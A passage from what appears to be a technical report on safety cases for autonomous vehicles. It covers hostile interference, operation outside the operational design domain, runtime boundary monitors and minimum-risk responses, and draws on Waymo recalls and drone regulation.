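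Hagenus changed both the observed path and the path that followed, while keeping the whole path physically drivable and close to the original manoeuvre, so that a left turn, for example, remained a left turn. The changes significantly increased prediction errors and collision rates in a state-of-the-art model. In some cases the model forecast a safe path for a vehicle that went on to collide with the automated car. A falsely predicted collision could make the car brake for no reason.

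These were computer tests with full access to the model. The method calculates how each small change to the path would affect the forecast, then keeps the changes within set limits. Hagenus notes that attacks without this access can be slow and unreliable, although an attacker might develop an attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. A real attacker would also have to drive the calculated path accurately, and the target's sensors would measure that path imperfectly. The thesis gives developers good reason to test their predictors this way, but it does not show that anyone could cause a crash with a commercial robotaxi.

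False signals from outside the car are a further concern. HORIBA MIRA recommends that a vehicle using wireless data should stay safe if someone corrupts the data or the signal disappears. Stopping may be safe enough for a single car, but if an attacker interfered with a signal that a whole fleet relied on, hundreds of cars might stop at once. Something similar happened without an attacker in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. According to the mayor, driverless cars got stuck in traffic lanes and blocked key streets.

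### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, as well as physical attacks such as damage to sensors. It leaves most details of information security to other documents but requires a security plan. UL provides lists of points to consider and expects design teams to add their own.

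The Safety Critical Systems Club asks developers to protect the system "appropriately" against hostile people, and intends this to cover more than cybersecurity. Its examples include pedestrians and cyclists who position themselves to influence a vehicle's path, and users who make unauthorised modifications. It also warns about people tampering with the software's training data. The club calls the possible scope "vast" and leaves developers to justify what counts as appropriate.

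Together, UL 4600 and ISO/SAE 21434 cover smashed sensors and hacked computers, but neither may cover a person who only holds the vehicle's bumper.

### Red teaming and its limits

The club suggests a broad red-team exercise to find physical attacks. This needs inventive people and people who understand how the vehicle would respond to unfamiliar situations. Because such understanding may be rare, the club proposes working in rounds. The red team suggests hostile acts, engineers use tests or simulation to find out what the vehicle would do, and the team uses the results in its next session.

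For the suburban car, the team might begin by having one person block the road ahead. In simulation, the car backs away, so the team puts a second person behind it in the next round. The engineers then have to decide what the car should do when it cannot move safely in any direction.

A computer program can run many more rounds if the simulator represents both the vehicle and its attackers well. But the club notes that learning software has often exploited flaws in simulators. An automated red team could therefore find attacks that work only in the simulation. It will also miss any attacks that the simulator cannot represent.

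Passengers are especially hard to represent in tests. Staff cannot ethically terrify members of the public to see how they react, yet the outcome may depend on that reaction. Gazetteer SF describes a video of men jumping on and off a stopped Waymo. According to a bystander, its passengers had got out. A test that assumes everyone stays behind locked doors would not cover passengers who leave the car.

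Red teaming also cannot establish how often a system will fail. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from 10,000 trouble-free roundabout entries, but not from 10,000 failed red-team attacks, because real attackers do not choose at random from the red team's list. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but red teaming cannot prove that there are no others.

### How much hostility a maker should foresee

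A car maker can plan for a crowd with fireworks by routing cars around it and making sure that passengers can get out quickly if a fire starts. Foreseeing such an attack does not oblige the maker to prevent it altogether, and nobody can reasonably expect the maker to build a car that withstands it.

Blocking a car to reach its passengers is clearly foreseeable. It takes no skill, it has happened repeatedly, and it works because the makers designed the car to stop for people. General Motors applied for its patent in May 2023, before any of the four trapping incidents described above. A maker launching a service today has no good excuse for leaving such attacks out of its safety case.

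A reasonable minimum would be to analyse every attack that anyone could carry out without special knowledge or equipment, and every attack that has already succeeded against a similar system. The makers can't realistically plan for every method a skilled team might invent, but they can limit the damage, for instance by ensuring that no single false signal can speed up the car or stop the entire fleet.

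Criminals are responsible for their own crimes, but makers cannot leave the problem entirely to the police, who offer limited protection. Police in Denver were unsure whether they could charge the man with the eggs, and police in San Francisco recorded the ten-minute attack on Watson's car only as "malicious mischief". Waymo refused to give Watson its video of the attack, saying he had no proper legal justification for the request. Waymo's video and support calls could help show how often people trap its passengers, and regulators could ask for those figures before accepting that such attacks are rare.

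## Analysing what happens outside the operational design domain

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and drove on. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), when it recalled 3,791 vehicles. If the suburban car did the same at the burst drain, it would start an excursion.

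Hawkins and colleagues devote one stage of their method to operation outside the operational design domain. The analyst describes the surroundings there, looks for hazardous scenarios, and maps how the system could leave the domain and return.

### Why a system ends up outside

Hawkins and colleagues list six ways a system can end up operating autonomously outside its operational design domain. Some explain why it crossed the limit, such as a sudden change in the surroundings or a badly defined boundary. Others explain why it carried on afterwards: it did not recognise the limit, recognised it too late, had nobody to hand control to, or took too long to hand over. Separating the two groups helps because a maker can often prevent the crossing long before the system has to detect it.

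Crossings have at least five causes:

| Cause | Example | Possible prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions change around the system | A burst drain floods the road | Flood warnings that keep cars away |
| The system moves across a limit | Lane closures divert a motorway-only car onto a minor road | A route that avoids known closures |
| A user takes it outside | A driver switches on a motorway system in town, as many did with Tesla's Autopilot | A system that refuses to start there |
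| The makers described the ODD too coarsely | A farm robot's ODD allows rain but not snow, and the robot meets sleet | A limit that the robot can measure |
| The site differs from the design | A street is steeper than the ODD allows | A survey before the service opens |

The ODD for Hawkins and colleagues' farm robot does not specify when sleet becomes snow, so two engineers could read the same log and disagree about whether, or when, the robot left it. A limit on wheel grip or visibility would be easier to apply than the word "snow".

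### The design and the deployment site

HORIBA MIRA proposes describing where vehicles will actually run separately from the ODD, and calls this description the target operating domain. The ODD can be generic, such as "urban roads with a 50 km/h limit", but the target operating domain has to name the specific routes or area.

The proposal, written mainly for low-speed vehicles, would also divide the safety case. The manufacturer would argue that the vehicle is safe within its ODD, and the operator would argue that its service is safe on the specific roads it uses. HORIBA MIRA would not let an operator test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then run it in Milton Keynes, because roads vary too much.

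Suppose the suburban car's ODD allows slopes of up to 8%, and the operator chooses a district with one street at 12%. The car would leave its ODD every time it used that street, even in perfect weather and with nothing broken. Comparing the ODD with a description of the district would reveal the problem before the first trip, and the operator could take the street off the car's map. The comparison is less useful for features that the ODD leaves out. If the ODD does not mention trams, a street with a tramline appears to comply.

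A survey also goes out of date. HORIBA MIRA uses a third term, the current operating domain, for a vehicle's surroundings at a given moment. These can fall outside both the design domain and the operator's description of the site, as they would when the drain bursts.

### Describing what lies outside

For Hawkins and colleagues, the analysis starts with the features outside the ODD that could affect the system. They suggest a table that compares conditions inside and outside. An invented one for the suburban car might include:

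| Feature | Inside the ODD | Outside | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Icy | Braking from 50 km/h takes about 96 metres instead of 14 |
| Water | Puddles | Floodwater | The car may lose grip or stall, and water hides the lane markings |
| Light | Daylight or street lighting | A power cut at night | The cameras may detect pedestrians later |
| People on foot | Mostly on the pavement | In the road, because the pavement is under water | They are closer to the car and have less room to move away |

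The braking figures assume 7 m/s² on a dry road and 1 m/s² on ice, and leave out the response time.

The last row is easy to forget. The makers based their behaviour bounds on how people act in ordinary conditions, so those bounds, like the tyres and cameras, may fail outside the ODD. On ice, a driver behind the suburban car cannot brake as hard as the makers assumed. A roadworker may step backwards into a lane without looking, because cones are supposed to keep cars out of it.

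The analyst then turns the table into hazardous scenarios, using the same formula as inside the ODD. At the flood, the suburban car has at least three options, and each could lead to harm:

- The car is approaching floodwater, and it drives on and loses control.
- The car is approaching floodwater with a van close behind, and it stops sharply.
- The car is at the edge of the water with a cyclist behind it, and it reverses.

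Designers can usually find a safe option inside the ODD, but outside it they may have to choose the least dangerous one, which in this case is probably to brake gently as soon as the car detects the water.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend established methods for this search, including HAZOP and STPA, and want people who know the outside conditions to take part. They don't expect the description to be complete, but they note that conditions outside the domain are often not very different from those inside. The car's existing sensors may therefore still work well enough to manage the situation. The analyst needs to check this for each condition, because a camera that works in the first ten minutes of heavy rain may be useless in a hailstorm.

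An action that is safe inside the ODD can be harmful outside it. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, bad weather blows a drone out to sea and it loses contact with its base station. Landing at once might be sensible over a field but may not be over water, so the drone has to detect that it has left its ODD and identify what kind of place it is now in.

### Four states and the moves between them

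Next, Hawkins and colleagues draw up a model with four states. A system is either operating autonomously or not, and is either inside its ODD or outside it. It can move from each state to any of the other three, which makes 12 possible transitions. They rate them roughly as follows:

| From | To autonomous, inside | To autonomous, outside | To not autonomous, inside | To not autonomous, outside |
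|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, inside | – | Increased risk | Should be safe if the handover succeeds in time | Should be safe if the handover succeeds in time |
| Autonomous, outside | Should be safe | – | Should be safe | Should be safe |
| Not autonomous, inside | Normal | **Should never happen** | – | Should be safe |
| Not autonomous, outside | Normal | **Should never happen** | Should be safe | – |

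An excursion begins when a system enters the "autonomous, outside" state, either by leaving its ODD while running or by starting up outside it. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the second route to an error in detection or processing. The Tesla crashes suggest that it can also result from a design that lets the driver switch the system on anywhere. If the suburban car had a steering wheel and a button for automatic driving, its makers would need to show that pressing the button on a flooded road did nothing.

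One of the forbidden transitions involves two changes at once, and bad timing could cause it. Suppose a driver presses the button at the end of a motorway. The software checks the road, finds a motorway and starts up two seconds later, when the car is already on a slip road. The check was correct when the software made it but is now out of date, so the software has to check again at the moment it takes control.

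The ratings are generic, so the analyst has to test each one against the actual system. The rating "should be safe" is doubtful for a driverless car that stops operating autonomously in floodwater. With no driver to take over, the car becomes an obstacle with passengers inside and water rising around it. Even returning to the ODD can be dangerous if the car speeds up as soon as the rain eases, while its brakes are still wet.

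Hawkins and colleagues describe similar problems for a ship that can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough. If the width varies along the route, the ship may have to hand control to the crew and take it back many times. If it keeps control as the channel narrows, it may reach water that it cannot navigate safely. Handing over in a wide stretch, while the ship is still inside its ODD, can also be dangerous because the crew may not be ready. A route with wider channels would avoid some of these handovers.

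### How a little time outside adds up

Time outside the ODD can be rare and still account for much of the danger. Suppose the suburban car has one hazardous event per million hours inside its ODD and one per thousand hours outside it, and spends 0.1% of its driving time outside. Over a million hours, the expected numbers are:

| | Hours | Events per hour | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | 999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 |
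| Outside the ODD | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | About 2 |

The time outside doubles the total, although a car that drives ten hours a day spends only 36 seconds a day outside. In general, if f is the share of time outside and the hourly rates inside and outside are r<sub>in</sub> and r<sub>out</sub>, the overall hourly rate is (1 − f) × r<sub>in</sub> + f × r<sub>out</sub>.

The sum helps the makers decide where to focus their effort. If they halve the rate inside the design domain, the total falls from about 2 to 1.5. They would get the same result by halving the time spent outside it, which might require only better use of weather forecasts.

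Both inputs are hard to measure, however. To show with 95% confidence that the rate outside is no higher than one event per thousand hours, the makers need about 3,000 hours outside without an event. If the car spends 0.1% of its driving time outside, collecting those hours in service would take about three million hours of driving. A test track is much faster, but only for conditions that the testers can reproduce. The share of time outside is also uncertain, because the makers usually learn of an excursion only if the car or somebody else notices it. If the car's logs miss half of the time outside, the true share is 0.2% and the expected number of events is three instead of two.

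An hourly rate can also mislead. Suppose the 1,000 hours consist of 10,000 excursions of six minutes each. One event then means a chance of 1 in 10,000 per excursion. If the danger is spread evenly over the six minutes, halving the length of each excursion halves the risk. But if most of the danger comes as the car hits the water, ending the excursion sooner reduces the risk only slightly, and the makers have to get the car to enter the water less often or more slowly.

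### How drone rules contain an excursion

Drone regulators deal with excursions partly by controlling the flight's surroundings. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for flights that are too risky for the simplest set of rules.

The operator first defines the flight geography, the space where the drone is meant to fly. If a gust pushes the drone into the surrounding contingency volume, the operator follows a prepared procedure, such as flying back or landing, to regain normal control. The ground risk buffer is the area on the ground beyond the contingency volume's outer edge, where the drone should come down if the operator has to end the flight. SORA's simplest rule makes this buffer at least as wide as the drone's height above the ground, so a drone flying at 100 metres needs a buffer at least 100 metres wide.

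A rough calculation shows when that rule works. If a drone's motors stop at a height of 100 metres, it takes about 4.5 seconds to reach the ground, ignoring air resistance. At 15 m/s it travels 68 metres sideways as it falls and lands inside the buffer. But if it flies on for three seconds past the edge before its motors stop, it travels another 45 metres and lands outside the buffer, 113 metres away. The buffer therefore protects people only if the operator or the drone can end the flight quickly.

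SORA also considers the area beyond the buffer, and sets stricter containment requirements if a stray drone could endanger more people there. Under the stricter requirement in version 2.0, the probability of leaving the flight geography and contingency volume has to be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure may take the drone beyond the ground buffer. The 1 in 10,000 figure limits how often drones leave, however long they stay outside, which makes sense because a drone can fall on somebody within seconds. Version 2.5 has low, medium and high levels of containment.

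Car makers can't copy the buffer directly, because a suburban street has people right beside the lane. But they could borrow the practice of limiting how often the car may leave its ODD, with stricter limits where the consequences would be worse. A car that might stray onto an icy but empty car park needs a less strict limit than one that might stray into a lane full of roadworkers.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

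Roadworkers faced that danger in 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars had entered freeway construction zones 13 times. In Phoenix in April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs and into roadworks that the authorities had planned. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

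Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back freeway traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

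On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the order also covers testing and remains in force until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) adds that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to emergency vehicles and construction zones.

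Waymo then paused all freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026)). On 20 November it announced two recalls, one over the closed lanes and one over officers directing traffic by hand (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Rivers reports that each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a final remedy for the closed-lane problem and still keeping its cars off freeways.

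Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents, but 11 entries are too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if the entries were independent, the true chance of a collision could be as high as 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. We also can't tell from the counts whether the June update helped without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways and how many closures they met before and after it.

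It is unclear whether these were excursions. Waymo (2026) describes its California ODD as including all types of road its services can reach, and lists freeways among them, so the cars were inside the ODD as they approached the closures. If the ODD excludes lanes closed for construction, an excursion began when a car passed the cones. Otherwise, "freeway" includes those lanes and the car never left its ODD.

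On either reading, the original failure happened inside the ODD. The cars were on open freeways and ramps when they missed the signs or planned a path between the cones. For the May incidents, Waymo blamed a failure to recognise the construction zone, software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Describing these cases only as excursions would be misleading, because it suggests that the surroundings suddenly changed, when the April closures were planned and signposted.

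The distinction affects the remedy. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone cannot tell from its own perception that it is leaving its ODD, so it needs better perception or separate information, such as a list of planned closures. A car that recognises the zone but enters it to avoid something else needs different priorities. The incident with the police cars was simpler to classify because the police were managing traffic on an open freeway, so the car was inside its ODD and failed to respond properly to other road users.

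The DMV could act without settling the question. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. Driving the same car on the same open freeway would have complied with the permit on 10 November but breached it on 12 November.

### Whether a maker can define risk away

Because the maker defines the ODD, it might improve its safety record by excluding conditions its cars handle badly. If snow is outside the ODD and a car crashes in snow, the maker can leave the crash out of its figures for driving within the ODD.

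An invented example shows when an exclusion is genuine. In a million hours of driving, a fleet spends 10,000 hours in heavy rain. It has one hazardous event in the rain and one in all other conditions. The maker could respond in three ways:

| The maker's choice | Events inside the ODD | Events outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep heavy rain in the ODD | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Exclude it on paper, but keep driving in it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
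| Exclude it and avoid 90% of the rainy hours | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

If the maker reports only events inside the ODD, the last two choices look the same. Only the total shows that one of them protects people. Excluding rain from the ODD doesn't remove the need to prepare for it, because the cars still spend 1,000 hours in it.

Waymo's first response to the flood was a useful exclusion because it changed where and when its cars drove. In NHTSA's recall report, Waymo described narrowing the approved scope of operation to exclude more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It enforced this through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. But drains can burst in dry weather, so cars still have to stop when they detect deep water. The restriction was an interim measure while Waymo developed a final remedy.

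Regulation partly stops makers from using the ODD for their own convenience. CPUC (2026), the Californian commission that regulates passenger services, explains that the maker identifies the ODD in its application but the California DMV decides whether its vehicles may operate. New DMV rules require most makers to certify at least 50,000 miles of testing on public roads throughout the intended ODD, so a maker can't test only on its easiest roads. At an average of 30 mph, though, that is less than 1,700 hours, far too few to reveal events that happen once in a million hours. According to an earlier DMV release, makers must also describe common conditions in which their vehicles cannot operate. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports that the department can now impose its own limits on location, speed, weather and fleet size.

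The objection succeeds against a safety case that stops at the edge of the ODD. It is much weaker against one that follows Hawkins and colleagues, who require a separate claim for time spent outside the ODD. They also point out that the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable are often not those who bear it. A maker may be satisfied that a crash in a closed lane happened outside the ODD, but a roadworker is in the same danger wherever the maker sets the boundary. Regulators should therefore ask makers to count every hazardous event that occurs while the system is driving, inside or outside the ODD, and to report how much time their vehicles spend outside it.

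## Detecting the boundary and reaching a safe state

The suburban car can respond to the flood only if its onboard ODD monitor identifies the water as a limit of its ODD. The safety case has to show that the monitor classifies conditions correctly and in time, and that the car's response leaves people safer than if it had driven on.

### From sensor readings to a verdict

A monitor needs limits that the car can measure. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) set such limits for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver gets out. They started with the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, traced the conditions that could contribute to it, and divided each into measurable bands. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, and the thickest fog band covers visibility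 below 60 metres. As the car drives, a Bayesian network (a model of linked probabilities) uses live readings to estimate how likely the car's object detector is to work properly in those conditions, and how uncertain that estimate is.

Sometimes a car can't directly measure a condition that its ODD limits. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose ODD sets a maximum intensity of rain. The car has no rain gauge, so it uses the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers and treats the switch to rapid wiping as the limit. They consider this acceptable because the wipers speed up in lighter rain than the ODD's maximum, so the car reacts early. But a substitute measurement can be wrong. Spray from a lorry could set off rapid wiping on a dry day, and a faulty sensor could leave the wipers slow in a downpour.

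Limits can also depend on each other. In another of their examples, a car may drive through fog only in daytime, below 60 mph and with at least 10 metres of visibility. Checking each limit separately would not keep this car safe, because at 60 mph it needs more than 50 metres to stop, even braking at 7 m/s². With a 0.3-second response time, it could stop within 10 metres only from about 22 mph (36 km/h) or less. The monitor should therefore calculate the permitted speed from the visibility.

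Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let software refine the limits by learning rules from simulated drives. An engineer should check the learned rules, as their published example shows. For a fast-moving car in heavier rain, the rules place the car inside its ODD when the fog value is below about 2,600 and outside it when the value is higher. If that value is visibility in metres, as it is elsewhere in their paper, the rules permit driving in thicker fog and forbid it in thinner fog.

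### Margins and flickering verdicts

The drone in an earlier example is allowed to fly in steady winds below 15 km/h. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that its monitor could use a limit of 12 km/h, to leave a margin for error and delay. Sensors are noisy, drift with age and may update slowly, and the software needs time to process their readings.

To check whether such a margin is wide enough, suppose the wind sensor can read 1 km/h too low and the wind can strengthen by 0.5 km/h every second. That leaves 2 km/h of the margin, or four seconds, for the drone to recognise the limit and land. If it needs 12 seconds, the margin has to be 7 km/h, so the drone must start landing at 8 km/h. The wider margin would make the drone safer, but would also ground it on many days when it could have flown safely.

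Readings close to a limit can also make the result switch back and forth. Suppose the drone measures winds of 11.8, 12.1, 11.9, 12.2 and 11.7 km/h in quick succession. With a single limit of 12, the result changes four times, and the drone could begin and abandon a landing twice. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which makes it harder to change the result back. For example, the drone might switch to "outside" at 12 km/h, and back to "inside" only after a full minute below 10. The same five readings would then produce one change. Hawkins and colleagues recommend biasing this rule towards recognising an exit early.

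### Twelve ways to get the boundary wrong

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to consider four moments: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. At each moment, the monitor can reach its verdict too early or too late, reach the wrong verdict, or hold a verdict for too short or too long a time. For the suburban car in a storm, the combinations might include:

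| Moment | Wrong time | Wrong verdict | Held for the wrong time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching from inside | The warning comes after the last safe place to pull over | Lorry spray looks like heavy rain, so the car stops needlessly | The warning clears at every lull, and the car keeps speeding up |
| Crossing out | The car notices ten seconds late and drives 139 metres outside at 50 km/h | Floodwater looks like a wet road, so the car drives in | The verdict returns to "inside" while the car is still in the water |
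| Approaching from outside | The car prepares to speed up too soon | A raised patch of road looks like the end of the flood | The car still expects to be inside shortly, although the rain is getting worse |
| Re-entering | The car recognises the dry road late and holds up traffic | The car never recognises the dry road and waits for a recovery crew | One dry second counts as the end of the storm |

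Developers have to decide which of these errors are hazardous and show that they have dealt with the hazardous ones. Hawkins and colleagues add that developers may also need simulation and mathematical analysis, because tests can only sample a complicated boundary.

### Unfamiliar data is not the same as an ODD exit

Designers can set numerical limits for wind and rain, but not for every strange object that might appear on a road. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the data used to train a neural network. One method raises an alarm when the network's best answer has a low confidence score. Another trains a second network to reconstruct familiar images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

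Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed these methods at the University of York. They explain that the training data only approximate the ODD, so an input can be unfamiliar without being outside it. The two signs below are their examples, and the steep street is the one from the previous section:

| | Similar to the training data | Different from the training data |
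|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A common road sign | A rare sign that appeared in very few training images |
| Outside the ODD | A street that is too steep but looks ordinary | A Chinese sign, seen by a car built for Europe |

The car needs both a detector of unfamiliar images, which could miss the steep street, and a monitor that checks only slope, weather and road type, which would miss the rare sign. Even with both, the car could misread a sign that was well represented in the network's training data but that the network failed to learn. Hodge and colleagues describe detectors that also look for this kind of failure by estimating the network's uncertainty.

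An unfamiliar situation isn't always unsafe, either. The suburban car can safely drive past a sculpture unlike anything in its training data. If it stopped for every such object, it would more often risk being hit from behind.

Hodge and colleagues warn that a detector that is right 99% of the time does not guarantee safety. Suppose the suburban car's detector examines ten images a second and wrongly raises an alarm for 1% of familiar ones. It would then produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The makers could require five alarms in a row before the car reacts, but that would take about half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres. It would also prevent fewer false alarms than the 1% rate suggests, because errors in successive images are not independent.

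Inputs that differ only slightly from the training data are especially hard to detect. In one study cited by Hodge and colleagues, a model trained on images and text identified such inputs with more than 90% accuracy when the researchers gave it the names of the unfamiliar classes, but a car maker can't name objects that nobody has anticipated. In another study, which tested 20 detection methods, mistakes in the training labels also made detection worse. Hodge and colleagues want developers to set measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

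### Deriving the boundary from recorded data

Experts usually write the ODD before anyone builds the system. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, tried to recover it from records instead. Their method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, gives any new condition a score between 0 and 1 according to how close it is to recorded ones:

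score = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the new condition's closeness to each recorded condition. If its closeness to three records is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and it is far from all the others, its score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.99. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using records they had set aside, accepting that the method would wrongly exclude about 10% of conditions like those.

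They tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn. The ODDs of both were already known, so they could check the answers:

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Accepted conditions that were truly inside | Over 99% | Over 99% |
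| Conditions inside the ODD that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The method rarely accepted a condition that it should have rejected, but it also rejected about half of the valid ones. This is consistent with the 10% limit, which applies to conditions that resemble the records, because many of the test conditions came from parts of the ODD that the records didn't cover. A monitor with this boundary would be conservative, and could raise many false alarms when an aircraft entered a valid but unrecorded situation.

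A simpler approach is to use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the records. This can include large gaps where there are no data. When Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical system's data, the convex hull still accepted 54.7% of test points in that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when they also specified that the region was out of bounds.

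The gradual score also allows early warnings. It falls as conditions move away from the records, so the system could slow down or alert an operator before the score reaches the threshold. But Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the suburban car had often driven on ice and avoided accidents by luck, this method would put ice inside its ODD. Experts still have to decide which recorded conditions belong in the ODD.

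### Four ways to respond

Once the system recognises that it is leaving its ODD, it needs what Hawkins and colleagues call a minimum risk strategy. The main options are:

| Response | When it can work | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Return inside | A submersible has sunk too deep and can rise | A storm surrounds the car, which cannot change the weather |
| Hand over to someone on board | The limit is predictable and the person has time to prepare | A drain bursts just ahead |
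| Ask for remote help | The connection works and an operator is free | A power cut disables the network, or hundreds of cars call at once |
| Stop | The system can find a safe place and the traffic behind can react | The car blocks an ambulance or stops in deepening water |

Some systems need a set of behaviours instead of a single action. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can enter a safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and listens for commands. An equivalent mode for a car is harder to design because the car carries passengers and has other people around it.

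### How early to warn a driver

Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car travels 35 × 20 = 700 metres in that time. If the driver does not respond, the car needs another 100 metres to stop, braking gently at 2 m/s². To stop inside its ODD, the car should therefore warn the driver 800 metres before the limit.

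A car can give that much notice of the end of a motorway, because the motorway is on its map. But if its sensors recognise floodwater from 150 metres away, the driver has only 7.5 seconds, so the car has to be able to stop by itself. Handover can be part of the plan for limits the car knows about in advance, but it can't be the only defence against sudden ones.

Besides needing time to take over, people are poor at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and they lose skills they seldom use. A driver who misunderstands what the car is doing may take over when it is already responding safely. During the handover, the driver and the car can also each behave as though the other were steering.

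### What a remote driver can add

A remote operator can help a driverless car only while the connection lasts. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote operator. The connection fails while the operator is controlling the car, so the software has to take over in a place it was not designed to handle.

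Braking in a straight line can be dangerous whether the car brakes hard or gently. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h with another car one second behind. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the first car also brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 12 metres, and the car behind hits it at about 38 km/h. If it brakes at 2 m/s², the driver behind has time to react, but the first car travels 48 metres through the roadworks with nobody steering it around the workers. An earlier simulation study by members of the same team found a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the disconnected vehicle braked only as hard as human drivers commonly do.

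Brettin and colleagues propose giving remote driving its own ODD, limited to situations where the vehicle could reach a minimal risk condition without the connection. In their example, the automated system can drive on a motorway in dry weather. A remote driver can continue in rain, because a separate onboard system can still stop the vehicle with low risk. Neither the automated system nor the remote driver may drive in snow, so an authority might permit the service in summer but not in winter.

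This closes a gap, because no company can guarantee a mobile network that it doesn't control. But it also makes remote driving much less appealing as a cheap way to extend an ODD, because the on-board system must handle the most difficult moment without human help. Brettin and colleagues concede that this makes the on-board system a highly automated driving system in its own right.

The remote drivers also need practice. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, studied drivers in Las Vegas working for Vay, which employs two of the three researchers. Vehicle control improved with up to 600 km of experience. Average speed rose mainly over the first 300 km and levelled off after 400 km at 21 to 25 km/h. An operator who only guided cars through 500-metre roadworks would need 800 such jobs to cover 400 km. The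 study included only driving inside the ODD, so it doesn't show how well experienced remote drivers handle an emergency outside it.

### What the makers have to prove

Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that the system will actually carry out its chosen strategy. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, show what this involves for automated trucks travelling between logistics hubs. The trucks' ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snow. To argue that leaving it creates no unreasonable risk, the makers need to support three claims:

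- The truck correctly identifies the conditions, such as the type of road and the amount of snow.
- It recognises when those conditions put it outside its ODD.
- It then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, meaning the actions that bring it to a minimal risk condition.

Loba and colleagues added the last claim for the trucks. The general template they started with lacked it, and they treat the omission as a fault. Without that claim, a safety case could describe an excellent monitor that isn't connected to anything.

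Small failure rates at each step add up. In an invented example, the truck identifies the conditions correctly in 99% of exits from its design domain, recognises 99.9% of those as exits, and completes the manoeuvre in 98% of the remaining cases. All three steps succeed in 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.98, or 96.9%, of exits, so at least one step would fail in about 31 of every 1,000.

Loba and colleagues would track how often the trucks in service fail to detect heavy snow and how often a manoeuvre reaches a minimal risk condition. A truck that fails to detect snow won't record the failure, so the makers need an independent source, such as weather stations. A manoeuvre that stops a truck in a live motorway lane might count as a success, even though it endangers other drivers.

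### When stopping makes things worse

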